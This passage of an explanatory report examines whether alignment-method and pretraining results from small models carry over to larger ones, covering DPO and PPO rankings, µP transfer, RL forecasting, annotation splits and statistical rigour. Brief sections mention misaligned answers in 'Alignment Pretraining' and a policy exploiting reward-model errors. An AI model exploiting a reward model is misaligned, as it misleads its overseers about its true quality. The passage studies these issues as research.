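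Some rankings have stayed fairly stable. Chowdhury and colleagues found the same order for robust, ordinary and conservative DPO with GPT-2 large and a 7B model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tested two versions of a loss for ranked lists of responses. The version based on total variation (a measure of the difference between two distributions) beat the one based on reverse KL divergence with Qwen 1.5B, Llama 3B and Llama 8B, but lost with Gemma 2B. The model family is a more likely cause of this exception than size, because the total variation version won with both the next smaller and the next larger model.

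Method rankings also differ between tasks when model size stays the same. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,500 training runs with a 2B Gemma policy. Each method had the same compute budget and was tried with three values for each of three settings. According to a 7B judge, IPO beat the SFT model on 69% of prompts in summarization but only 51% in dialogue, while DPO won 69% in both. Across all 18 methods in the results, Kendall's tau between the two tasks is about 0.6. Many methods changed rank, although the weak ones mostly stayed weak.

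Studies disagree on whether PPO or DPO is better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained both on identical data and found that PPO did better on every dataset. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Spangher and colleagues found the opposite, with win rates of 69% for DPO and 58% and 59% for PPO. Their version of DPO collected new preference pairs during training, which ordinary DPO doesn't do, and this may explain much of the disagreement. Experiments on models of different sizes can also disagree because they use different versions of a method, and a reader who sees only the sizes could mistake this for an effect of scale.

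No controlled ranking of preference methods extends from 125 million parameters to production scale. The OPT comparison stops at 1.3 billion, and the largest model in any of these multi-size comparisons has 14 billion. Bai and colleagues covered a much wider range, from 13 million to 52 billion, but they compared models trained with RLHF to models trained without it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that their reward curves were roughly parallel across policy sizes. This is encouraging because it suggests that one method can behave similarly at many sizes, but it doesn't show whether the ranking of different methods stays the same.

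### Why a ranking can reverse

A ranking can reverse simply because larger models start from a higher accuracy. Suppose that SFT moves a model halfway from its current accuracy to 77%, and that DPO doubles the odds of a correct answer. Neither effect depends on model size. Before either kind of training, Li's models scored 31% at 1.5B and 76% at 7B. From those starting points, SFT would reach 54% and DPO 48% at 1.5B, while SFT would reach 76% and DPO 86% at 7B. The measured scores were 54% for SFT and 49% for DPO at 1.5B, and 76% for SFT and 84% for DPO at 7B.

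These two rules are only an illustration, since their numbers were chosen to fit, and they fail for SFT at 0.5B, where they predict 48% and Li measured 34%. But they show that imitation can help a weak model a lot and a strong one only a little. Under these rules, the better method changes at a starting accuracy of 43%, regardless of the number of parameters. A researcher could test this without a larger model by giving the small one easier problems to raise its starting accuracy.

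A model's starting ability can also determine whether methods differ enough to rank. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the gaps between losses appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty and were much smaller on easier and harder ones. A given task becomes easier as the model grows, so the gaps may appear at one size and disappear at the next. Starting ability also affects how well online methods perform. SGRPO was slightly worse than DPO at 0.5B and nearly nine points better at 1.5B, which Li attributes to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from.

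Hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, are another possible cause. Li kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for every preference method in the main comparison, and this value is a poor match for SimPO. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin, which Li set to 0.5. The pressure on a pair begins to ease off only around the point where the first two terms differ by the margin. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the average log-probabilities per token must then differ by 5, so the preferred response's tokens have to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. In practice this hardly ever happens, and SimPO keeps pushing on every pair with nearly constant force. With $\beta$ at 2, which is close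 to the usual setting for SimPO, a difference of 28% would be enough.

Li's results therefore show how a badly tuned SimPO ranks at each size, and a well-tuned one might not have been last at 1.5B. Even when researchers tune every method at the small size, the best settings may change as the model grows, and some methods may be more sensitive than others. Pretraining has a similar problem. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that when very small models, including GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, were trained at an unusually low learning rate, their dataset rankings were much closer to those of larger models.

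Li's main explanation for the reversal at 7B is answer format. A strict test requires a model both to solve the problem and to present the answer correctly. When models fail half the problems, differences in reasoning can easily outweigh differences in format, but when they solve more than 80%, a few points lost to formatting can decide the ranking. If Li is right, the reversal mostly reflects how well each method teaches the answer format, and a preference study judged by people or a reward model might not show it.

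The reference model can matter too, because DPO's loss compares only the two responses in each preference pair and doesn't directly limit the probability of other responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The preference data rank the first above the second, and the reference never produces the third. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time has a DPO loss of zero, because the first is infinitely more probable than the second. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out, because the penalty is infinite for any policy that gives a response the reference never gives.

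A real network distributes the remaining probability according to how it generalizes from the responses it has seen. A large model may move it to other good responses, while a 125M-parameter model may move some of it to nonsense. If so, PPO's explicit penalty would help the small model more, and PPO's advantage over DPO could shrink as models get larger. No one seems to have measured this directly.

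SimPO may have done poorly in small models because it has neither a reference model to limit how far the policy moves nor an SFT term to keep the preferred responses probable. ORPO also lacks a reference model, but it has an SFT term, and it did well in Li's 1.5B comparison. At 7B, LoRA could have limited how far the SimPO policy moved, since it trains only a small add-on. The 3B runs are evidence against this explanation, because SimPO did equally badly there with LoRA, but those are also the runs with the suspicious exact matches. Full fine-tuning of the 7B model with SimPO would show whether LoRA made the difference.

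## When have small experiments predicted large-scale results?

Small experiments have often predicted the results of larger ones in pretraining, where researchers have trained enough models at each size to count how often the predictions were wrong. They have also guided a few decisions about fine-tuning. There are far fewer examples for alignment methods, but in one of them, the main technique from an experiment on 124M-parameter models later appeared in a production model.

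### Choosing pretraining data

Developers can rarely afford to train a large model on every candidate text collection, so they usually train a small model on each and use the collection that scores best for the large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this method identifies the right collection. They pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections with three random seeds, and scored them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For every pair of collections, they then checked whether the one that scored better with the small models also scored better with the 1B models.

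Experiments with 150-million-parameter models gave the right choice for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs and the wrong one for about 60 pairs. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150M run used only about 2% of the compute of a 1B run.

The wrong choices probably lose less performance than one would expect from the 20% error rate, since pairs of nearly equal quality are the easiest to get wrong. If the scores at both sizes were Gaussian, the formula that connects a reward model's pairwise accuracy to its correlation with true reward would apply here too, and an accuracy of 80% would correspond to a correlation of 0.81. A developer who chose the top collection at 150M would then get, on average, 81% of the improvement that the best collection at 1B offers over a typical one.

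The small models' reliability depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they ranked the collections well with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the only models that ranked the collections much better than chance were partly trained 1B models. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models predict best on benchmarks where scores vary little between repeated runs but widely between collections.

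When the team scored small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, rankings on two programming benchmarks went from little better than chance to about 80% correct, even though the team still judged the 1B models by accuracy. With graded metrics like this one, a model of about 10 million parameters, using 0.01% of the target compute, was enough to pass 80% correct on several benchmarks. On two mathematics benchmarks, the change helped only when the team also judged the 1B models by probability.

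Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results at several small sizes and extending it to 1B. None led to better decisions than ranking the collections at one size with the same compute. This is surprising because, of the two approaches, only curve fitting can predict that one collection will overtake another. The team often saw such crossings in the data but had trouble telling them from noise. For some collections, the scores of 1B runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of up to two points.

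In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and recorded each model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they measured how closely the small models' losses followed those of the 760M models as the training data changed. The correlation was generally high for 57M models, which used 175 times less compute than the 760M ones. For 40M models, which used 370 times less, it stayed high on four test sets but fell on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

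Small models sometimes helped predict larger models' results on tasks the small models couldn't do. On HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of common-sense reasoning, some of the small models answered no better than chance, yet their losses still closely tracked those of the 760M models. This is possible because a model's loss can improve long before its accuracy does.

Even so, a high correlation didn't guarantee the best decision. In a second experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used models of 125 to 760 million parameters to select training documents for a 760M model. Training on the selected documents worked better than training on random ones, whatever the size of the selecting model. But the benefit began to shrink once the selecting model used about a quarter of the 760M model's compute, and a 125M model uses only about 1/37. The two experiments probably differ because the second posed a harder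 choice. Six of the ten datasets in the first came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and a tiny model can more easily learn that Wikipedia differs from ordinary web pages than learn which of two web pages is more useful.

### Tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a 40-million-parameter one

Researchers can also use small models to choose hyperparameters for large ones, provided they correct for size. For example, the best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. *Tensor Programs V*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, uses maximal update parametrization (µP), which rescales a network so that the best settings stay roughly the same as it grows.

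The reason for the rescaling is easiest to see in a single unit of the network, which adds up $n$ inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$. Here $n$ is the width, or hidden size. The inputs are about 1 in size, and the weights start as random numbers of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is about 1 at any width. But training changes each weight in a direction that depends on its input, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. The Adam optimizer moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, which gives

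$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i\Big| \approx \sqrt{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = 1, \qquad \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta w_i\, x_i\Big| \approx \eta\, n$$

If the width n rises from 256 to 4,096 and the learning rate stays the same, each step changes a unit's output 16 times as much. µP therefore makes the learning rate of the hidden layers proportional to $1/n$, with similar rules for the starting weights and the output layer. Researchers can then search for the best settings on a narrow model and use them on a wide one, which Yang and colleagues call µTransfer.

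According to Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP)*, the page that accompanies the paper, a model trained with settings found on a 40M-parameter model beat the published results of the 6.7B version of GPT-3. The large model had 168 times as many parameters as the small one, and the search for settings used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. In another test, settings found on a 13M-parameter model led to better results than those published for BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters. These comparisons show that the transferred settings were better than the ones in the original papers. Showing that they were the best possible at 6.7 billion parameters would have required a search at that size.

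µP also has limits within pretraining. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that µTransfer works mainly in the early part of training, and that researchers have to adjust weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights) to make it last.

Fine-tuning is different because it starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, and the usual small base models come from families that their developers didn't train with µP. Two papers from 2026 adapt the idea to fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives how the learning rate should change with a model's width and with the rank of a LoRA add-on, which determines how many parameters the add-on has. Depending on how the add-on is initialized, the best learning rate is either about the same at every rank or inversely proportional to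 rank. The paper's experiments confirm these rules across ranks and show that for one type of add-on the best learning rate also works for full fine-tuning.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts with a search for the best learning rate when training only the last block (layer) of a model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Llama-3.2-1B, dividing that rate by the square root of the number of blocks gave the best rate for training all of them. For a model with 16 blocks, this means dividing by four.

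Both shortcuts save computation within a single model. Neither paper reports finding the best learning rate on a small model and then using it to fine-tune a larger one. No one seems to have published such a test for preference training, where the best $\beta$ could also change with model size. A team that tunes DPO on a model with 125 million parameters therefore has no tested rule for converting its settings to one with 7 billion.

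### Forecasting the rest of a reinforcement learning run

A different kind of forecast uses the early part of a training run to predict the rest of it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this for mathematics problems with checkable answers. They fitted the pass rate $R_C$ after $C$ GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve:

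$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

The team measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. For their largest run, on an 8B model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. They did the same for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast up to 45,000. The measured pass rates closely followed both forecasts. From three repeated runs of their method, they estimated the uncertainty in $A$ at about 0.02.

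The curve also explains how a short comparison can pick the wrong method. In an invented example, two methods start from a pass rate of 20% and have $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 2,000 hours, the first method leads 40% to 36%. They are tied at 5,000 hours, and after 20,000 the second leads 55% to 49%. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in real training runs, where smaller batches and shorter responses both looked better early on but had lower ceilings.

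A team can avoid this mistake by comparing fitted ceilings instead of current scores, but only after training for long enough. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the fits less stable. Their forecasts were also good mainly for stable methods. Some of the alternatives they tried became unstable after about 4,000 hours, which no smooth curve fitted to the earlier training would have predicted.

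None of these forecasts extrapolates from one model size to another. Khatri and colleagues fitted separate curves for the 8B model and Scout, and they list a law that covers model size as future work. One of their results differed between the two models. Their final method computes the output layer in 32-bit precision, which avoids small mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Removing this feature made little difference in the 8B run, so a team with only that model could reasonably have dropped it, but removing it from the Scout run hurt performance.

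### Dividing an annotation budget

For fine-tuning, the most extensive test of small models as guides concerns how to divide an annotation budget. A developer can pay annotators to write example responses for SFT or to supply preference labels for the stage after it. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model can be used to find a good split for a larger one. They trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness, with total budgets of up to 15,000 examples. In each case they used 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the examples for SFT and the rest for DPO, or for GRPO in a second set of runs.

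The best split at one size did not consistently predict the best split at another, especially for Qwen 2.5. The team therefore looked for all near-optimal splits, meaning those that scored at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the highest score for a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 10%, these splits covered 55 to 75% of the possible range on most tasks for the 7B and 8B models.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a procedure. A developer tests the five splits on the smallest model in a family, finds the near-optimal range and uses its midpoint for the large model. In runs with Llama and Qwen 2.5 models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases with a 5% tolerance and 97.1% with a 10% tolerance.

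These success rates are high, but the target is easy to hit. At a tolerance of 10%, a split chosen at random would often succeed, and always dividing the budget evenly might do better without any small experiment. The rates would be more informative if they were compared with the success rate of an even split. The tolerance is also large compared with the differences between training methods. If the best split solves 80% of problems, one that solves 76% counts as a success at a 5% tolerance, but many of the gaps between preference losses are no larger than those four points.

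The team also found that the near-optimal range generally widens as models grow, but they caution that this is partly because the tolerance is a percentage of the best score. A 5% tolerance allows a loss of two points when the best score is 40 and four points when it is 80. Larger models score higher, so more splits count as near-optimal even if the choice of split matters just as much.

The procedure also saves less money than it appears to. Testing the two extreme splits at a budget of 10,000 examples requires 10,000 written responses and 10,000 preference labels, twice the budget. Wang and colleagues calculate that human annotation costs thousands of times more per example than the computation. The procedure is most useful for someone who already has plenty of both kinds of data and wants to know how to divide a fixed number of training examples without testing every split on a large model.

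### Pretraining with human preferences at 124 million parameters

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an alignment method on models almost exactly the size of those used in small fine-tuning studies. They questioned the usual practice of first training a model to imitate everything in its data, including insults and private information, and then training it not to reproduce such text. They trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, using an automatic scorer during pretraining to signal which text was undesirable.

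The experiment used three tasks: avoiding toxic language, scored by a toxicity classifier; avoiding personal information such as email addresses, scored by a personal-information detector; and writing Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide, scored by a style checker. A 124M-parameter model can do all three to some degree. Harder tasks are useless at this size because the scores would all be near the minimum.

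The team compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that use the scores:

| Method | How it uses the scores |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code |
| Filtering | Discards documents with poor average scores |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes the tokens in poorly scored passages less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives passages with better scores more weight |
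| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, after subtracting the score that the model predicts |

With conditional training, the model still learns from bad text, but it also learns that bad text follows the "bad" marker. Researchers then prompt the model with the "good" marker when they use it. Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each model. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, about a thirteenth. To check for lost ability, they measured how far each model's text distribution was from GPT-3's. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both measures at once in any of the three tasks.

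The ranking had exceptions. Filtering scored better on style in the code task, and of the five methods it produced the models that were best at programming. Unlikelihood training made the model the most resistant to prompts that another language model had designed to provoke toxic replies, but the least resistant to prompts meant to elicit personal information. So even at one model size, the best method depended partly on the task and the test.

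Korbak and colleagues also compared pretraining with fine-tuning. They pretrained models in the ordinary way on half or nine-tenths of the data, then switched to the same conditional method for the rest. Using the markers from the start always gave better scores. For personal information, where lower is better, the final score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half only, and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth.

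Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to production models. First, the fine-tuning was supervised. The team also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because its results weren't competitive at this size. Developers of large models would want to know whether conditional pretraining beats reinforcement learning, and a 124M model was poorly suited to testing that. Second, the same scorers labelled the training data and judged the results. Any text that the toxicity classifier wrongly rates as harmless would therefore count as a success, much as a policy earns reward by exploiting a reward model's errors.

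The team trained only one size of model, so they could not measure how the effect changes with size. They had a plausible reason to expect a benefit in larger models, because earlier work had found that language models become more resistant to forgetting their training data as they grow. This should make bad habits from pretraining harder to remove afterwards.

Google used conditional training in a much larger model, PaLM 2, which it released in May 2023. The model includes control tokens for toxicity, as Synced (2023) reported. Korbak and colleagues cite it as follow-up work that got good results by adding the tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data, which takes less work than marking all of it. Anil, Dai and colleagues (*PaLM 2 Technical Report*, 2023) say that the model allows control over toxicity when it generates text, without affecting its other capabilities. This agrees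 with the result at 124M that conditional training reduces ability only slightly. But PaLM 2 doesn't confirm the ranking, because using a technique in one model family doesn't compare it with filtering or the other three methods.

Later work also aligned models during pretraining, but used different methods. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes instructions for rewriting harmful text as a conversation in which a parent explains a sensitive subject to a middle-schooler. As in conditional training, the model still learns about the subject, but the rewritten text omits the harmful wording and needs no marker.

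*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied models with 6.9 billion parameters, 56 times the size of Korbak and colleagues' models. It tested whether a model behaves worse after training on many descriptions of misbehaving AI systems. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened this effect but didn't remove it. The added documents only slightly reduced the models' general ability.

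That result supports the 124M experiment's broader claim that what a model learns about good behaviour in pretraining still matters after fine-tuning. But it comes from a different intervention and a different measure, so it can't show whether the thirteenfold drop in toxicity would recur at 6.9 billion parameters. The ranking of the five methods also comes only from 124M models. The small experiment was a good guide to which idea was worth pursuing, but no one appears to have tested most of its specific findings on larger models.

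### Conditions for a successful forecast

The table shows how far each of these studies extrapolated and how the researchers checked the result.

| Study | Increase in parameters | Quantity measured | Check at the larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 7 times (150M to 1B) | Benchmark accuracy or answer probability | All 25 collections at 1B |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 13 times (57M to 760M) | Loss | All ten datasets at 760M |
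| Yang and colleagues | 168 times (40M to 6.7B) | Pretraining performance | Published results for the same size |
| Khatri and colleagues | None (longer training) | Pass rate on 1,000 problems | The rest of the same run |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to about 8 times | Task score within 5 or 10% of the best | Runs at up to 8B |
| Korbak and colleagues | None | Score from an automatic classifier | None in the original study |

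The successful forecasts mostly used quantities that change gradually, such as a loss, a probability or an average over thousands of attempts. When the models differed in size, the researchers also adjusted the training. Magnusson and colleagues set the batch size and learning rate by a formula that depends on model size, Khaddaj and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more data, and µP is a rule for such adjustments. An unadjusted learning rate can make a small model less reliable for predicting large-scale results, as it did when researchers used GPT-2 small and OPT-125M to rank datasets.

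Magnusson and colleagues made decisions as good from one small size as from a trend fitted through several, although researchers often recommend fitting a trend. Several sizes were essential, however, for discovering when a model is too small. Khaddaj and colleagues needed their 57M models to know that the 40M models did poorly on two test sets because they were too small.

Some alignment evaluations use measures that change gradually enough to be suitable for predicting large-scale results, such as a gold reward model's score or the loss on unseen preference pairs. Win rates and rates of misaligned answers are less suitable. If an effect depends on an ability that small models lack, there may be no trend to measure in small experiments.

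Random variation is a more serious obstacle, because alignment methods often differ less than text collections do. If two methods are only a point apart, single runs at two model sizes will often rank them differently even if the true order is the same. A small experiment can therefore appear to be a poor guide only because the methods are nearly equal.

Alignment research is weakest on the remaining conditions. The field has no tested rule for adjusting preference-training settings to model size, and few teams check a result from a small model on a much larger one. Teams that do may find that a real advantage has shrunk, as the speedups from new pretraining optimizers did between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters.

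The increase from a 125M model to the total size of Mistral Large 4 is also much larger, at 8,400-fold compared with 168-fold in the µP experiment. µP predicts good settings for a method, not which method is best. The measured success rates for predicting rankings apply to increases of about tenfold.

### Failures that nobody sees

The published literature probably overstates how often small experiments predict large-scale results. Suppose 100 teams try to reproduce a small-model result in a large model, and half succeed. If 80% of the successful teams publish and only 20% of the others do, readers will see 40 successes and 10 failures, so small experiments will appear to predict large-scale results 80% of the time. No one knows the real publication rates, but a team whose idea worked at 125 million parameters and failed at 7 billion has little reason to write a paper.

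If a small experiment wrongly rejects a good method, no one trains a large model with it, so no one learns of the mistake. Magnusson and colleagues note this problem in earlier work on choosing data. Researchers had either trained one large model on the chosen data and shown that it performed well, or shown that they could predict the scores of a few large models. They hadn't trained large models on the data they rejected. The same objection applies to PaLM 2 as evidence for conditional training.

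*DataDecide* and the study by Khaddaj and colleagues are less open to this bias, because they trained large models on every option and reported both failures and successes. No study of preference methods has done this at a comparable scale, although it would take far less compute. *DataDecide* used about 820,000 GPU-hours. By the same arithmetic as for the DPO run on 60,000 preference pairs, one run on a 7B model takes about nine GPU-hours, so 25 methods with three seeds each would take about 700. Trying 24 combinations of settings for every method would raise the total to about 17,000 GPU-hours before evaluation, or 2% of what *DataDecide* used.

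## How should a small-model study be designed so that its claim carries upward?

The hypothetical team from earlier flips a fifth of the labels in a preference dataset and finds that its modified loss beats DPO by six points of win rate on OPT-125M. Before claiming anything about larger models, the team has to rule out chance and poor tuning of DPO, measure how the gain changes with model size, and work out what causes it. Suppose each run uses 60,000 preference pairs and the test set has 1,319 prompts, the same number as GSM8K's test set. A 7B gold reward model compares each response with one from the SFT model, and DPO wins about half of these comparisons. The team's results below are also invented.

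### How many prompts and how many runs

On $n$ prompts, a win rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 1.4 points here. The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of 1.9 points, so its 95% margin is 3.8 points. The six-point gain exceeds this margin, but a three-point gain wouldn't. Smaller test sets can be badly misleading. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about reinforcement learning on a few GPUs, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the test set grew to 500 samples.

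The two policies answer the same prompts, so their scores aren't independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between the scores on each prompt and computing the standard error of those differences. If the policies get different results on a share $d$ of the $n$ prompts and the gain is small, the standard error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If $d$ is 20%, the margin of error falls from 3.8 points to 2.4 with no additional prompts.

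Sampling several responses to each prompt also reduces the variance in a model's score, up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer per question removes a third of the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds. Related prompts make the score less precise. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large once Miller accounted for the grouping. A test set with several prompts from each conversation needs the same correction.

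These margins apply only to the two policies that the team happened to train. Another random seed would give different policies, and more test prompts can't remove that variation. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs per method needed to detect a true gain $\delta$ is about

$$n_{\text{runs}} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With $\sigma$ at 2 points, a one-point gain takes about 63 runs per method. A six-point gain takes about four. (The formula gives two, but it assumes that the team already knows $\sigma$.)

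The 126 runs needed to detect a one-point gain take ten minutes each on a 125M model, or 21 GPU-hours in total. On a 70B model, they would take nearly 12,000 GPU-hours and require more than a terabyte of GPU memory. The strongest argument for working at 125M is that repeating runs takes little compute, although many small studies don't take advantage of this.

The standard deviation depends on the method, the task and the amount of training, so the team can't use a value from another paper. In Li's comparison at 1.5B, it ranged from 0.2 points for IPO to 1.8 for SimPO. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 4.4 points when fine-tuning a 35B model with LoRA. Detecting even the paper's largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method. One extra control run overturned five conclusions in the paper's draft. In *Fairness Beyond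 a Single Run* (2026), a study of fine-tuned speech models, detecting the same difference took five seeds with 460 hours of speech but only one with 960.

A pilot study with six DPO runs gives only a rough estimate of how much win rates vary between runs. If the six win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.9 points, and detecting a one-point gain could take anywhere from 25 to 380 runs.

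### Pairing runs and checking the procedure

Pairing works for training runs as well as prompts. The team can train both methods on the same preference data in the same order, then change the data and the order for the next run. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, each method needs 32 runs instead of 63.

A new seed on the same data may reveal little of the variation in results. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used three separate batches of training data with eight seeds each and found that the seed alone explained at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the choice of data and from variation specific to each run. The invented team should therefore draw a new set of 60,000 pairs, with new flips, for each pair of runs. It should also confirm that changing the seed changes the policy, because a bug in Li's software kept it from doing so.

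The team can test its whole procedure by comparing DPO with itself. If one group of DPO runs often appears significantly better than another, the team's error bars are too small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a "significant" difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer responded to such problems with *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide to choosing the number of runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software still reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

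If the team finds no gain, it should report how large a gain it could have missed, which is much more useful than reporting "no significant difference". *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) does this for pretraining. With one setting of its method, the loss went up with some seeds and down with others, but the interval ruled out an improvement of more than 0.0049.

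Testing many versions of a method raises the chance of a false positive. If the team tests eight versions of its loss at the 5% level and none of them works, it has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.625%, which raises the number of runs needed to detect a one-point gain from 63 per method to 103. Alternatively, the team can choose one version using separate validation prompts, then test only that version with new runs at the 5% level. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

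### Tuning DPO as carefully as the new loss

Suppose the team tries 24 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for its own loss, with one run each, and runs DPO once with default settings. Even if neither the loss nor the settings make any difference, the best of the 24 runs will beat DPO by 3.9 points on average, which is most of a six-point gain.

Both methods should therefore get the same number of trials. If the new loss has an additional setting to tune, DPO can use the matching trials to test more closely spaced learning rates. When the best value is at the edge of the range, the team should extend the range. It should choose settings on the validation prompts and then measure the gain with new runs on the test prompts, so that a lucky tuning run doesn't count towards the result.

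Two methods with identical settings may not be equally well tuned. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them. They also saw loss curves cross more than once as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so comparing the optimizers halfway through could have led to the wrong choice.

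The team has to repeat the search at each model size, because the best settings can change with size. Trying 24 combinations for both losses takes about 8 GPU-hours at 125M, 22 at 350M and 83 at 1.3B. For one larger model, the team could extrapolate the trend in the best settings and try a few values on either side of the predicted ones, for both methods.

The baseline also needs fair test settings. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that changing the temperature (how random the sampling is) could move a score by up to 15 points, and changing the computing cluster could move it by up to 8. They then re-evaluated published models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using the same software and hardware for every model and the best sampling settings for each, and repeated the tests on small benchmarks ten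 times.

Many claimed gains disappeared in the new tests. Open-RS's developers had applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5B DeepSeek model and reported gains of 10 to 15%. When retested, the original model solved 28.7% of AIME 2024 problems and the three Open-RS models solved 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Of the methods applied to the DeepSeek model, only DeepScaleR gave robust gains across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did clearly improve base models that lacked the DeepSeek model's prior training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

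Another model in these tests, STILL-3, shows why the number of benchmarks matters. It beat the original DeepSeek model by six points on AIME 2024, and a t-test on the ten repetitions gives p = 0.02. But the study used six benchmarks, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.008, and the lead on AIME 2025 was under two points. Hochlehnert and colleagues reasonably count STILL-3 as no significant improvement. Each repetition sampled new answers from the same trained model, so the repetitions measure variation in testing but not in training. They also don't make up for AIME having only 30 problems.

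### Random rewards and the choice of model family

Even a well-measured gain may have little to do with what the method is supposed to teach. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers and 24.1 points from rewarding a particular wrong answer. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing or got worse with random or wrong-answer rewards.

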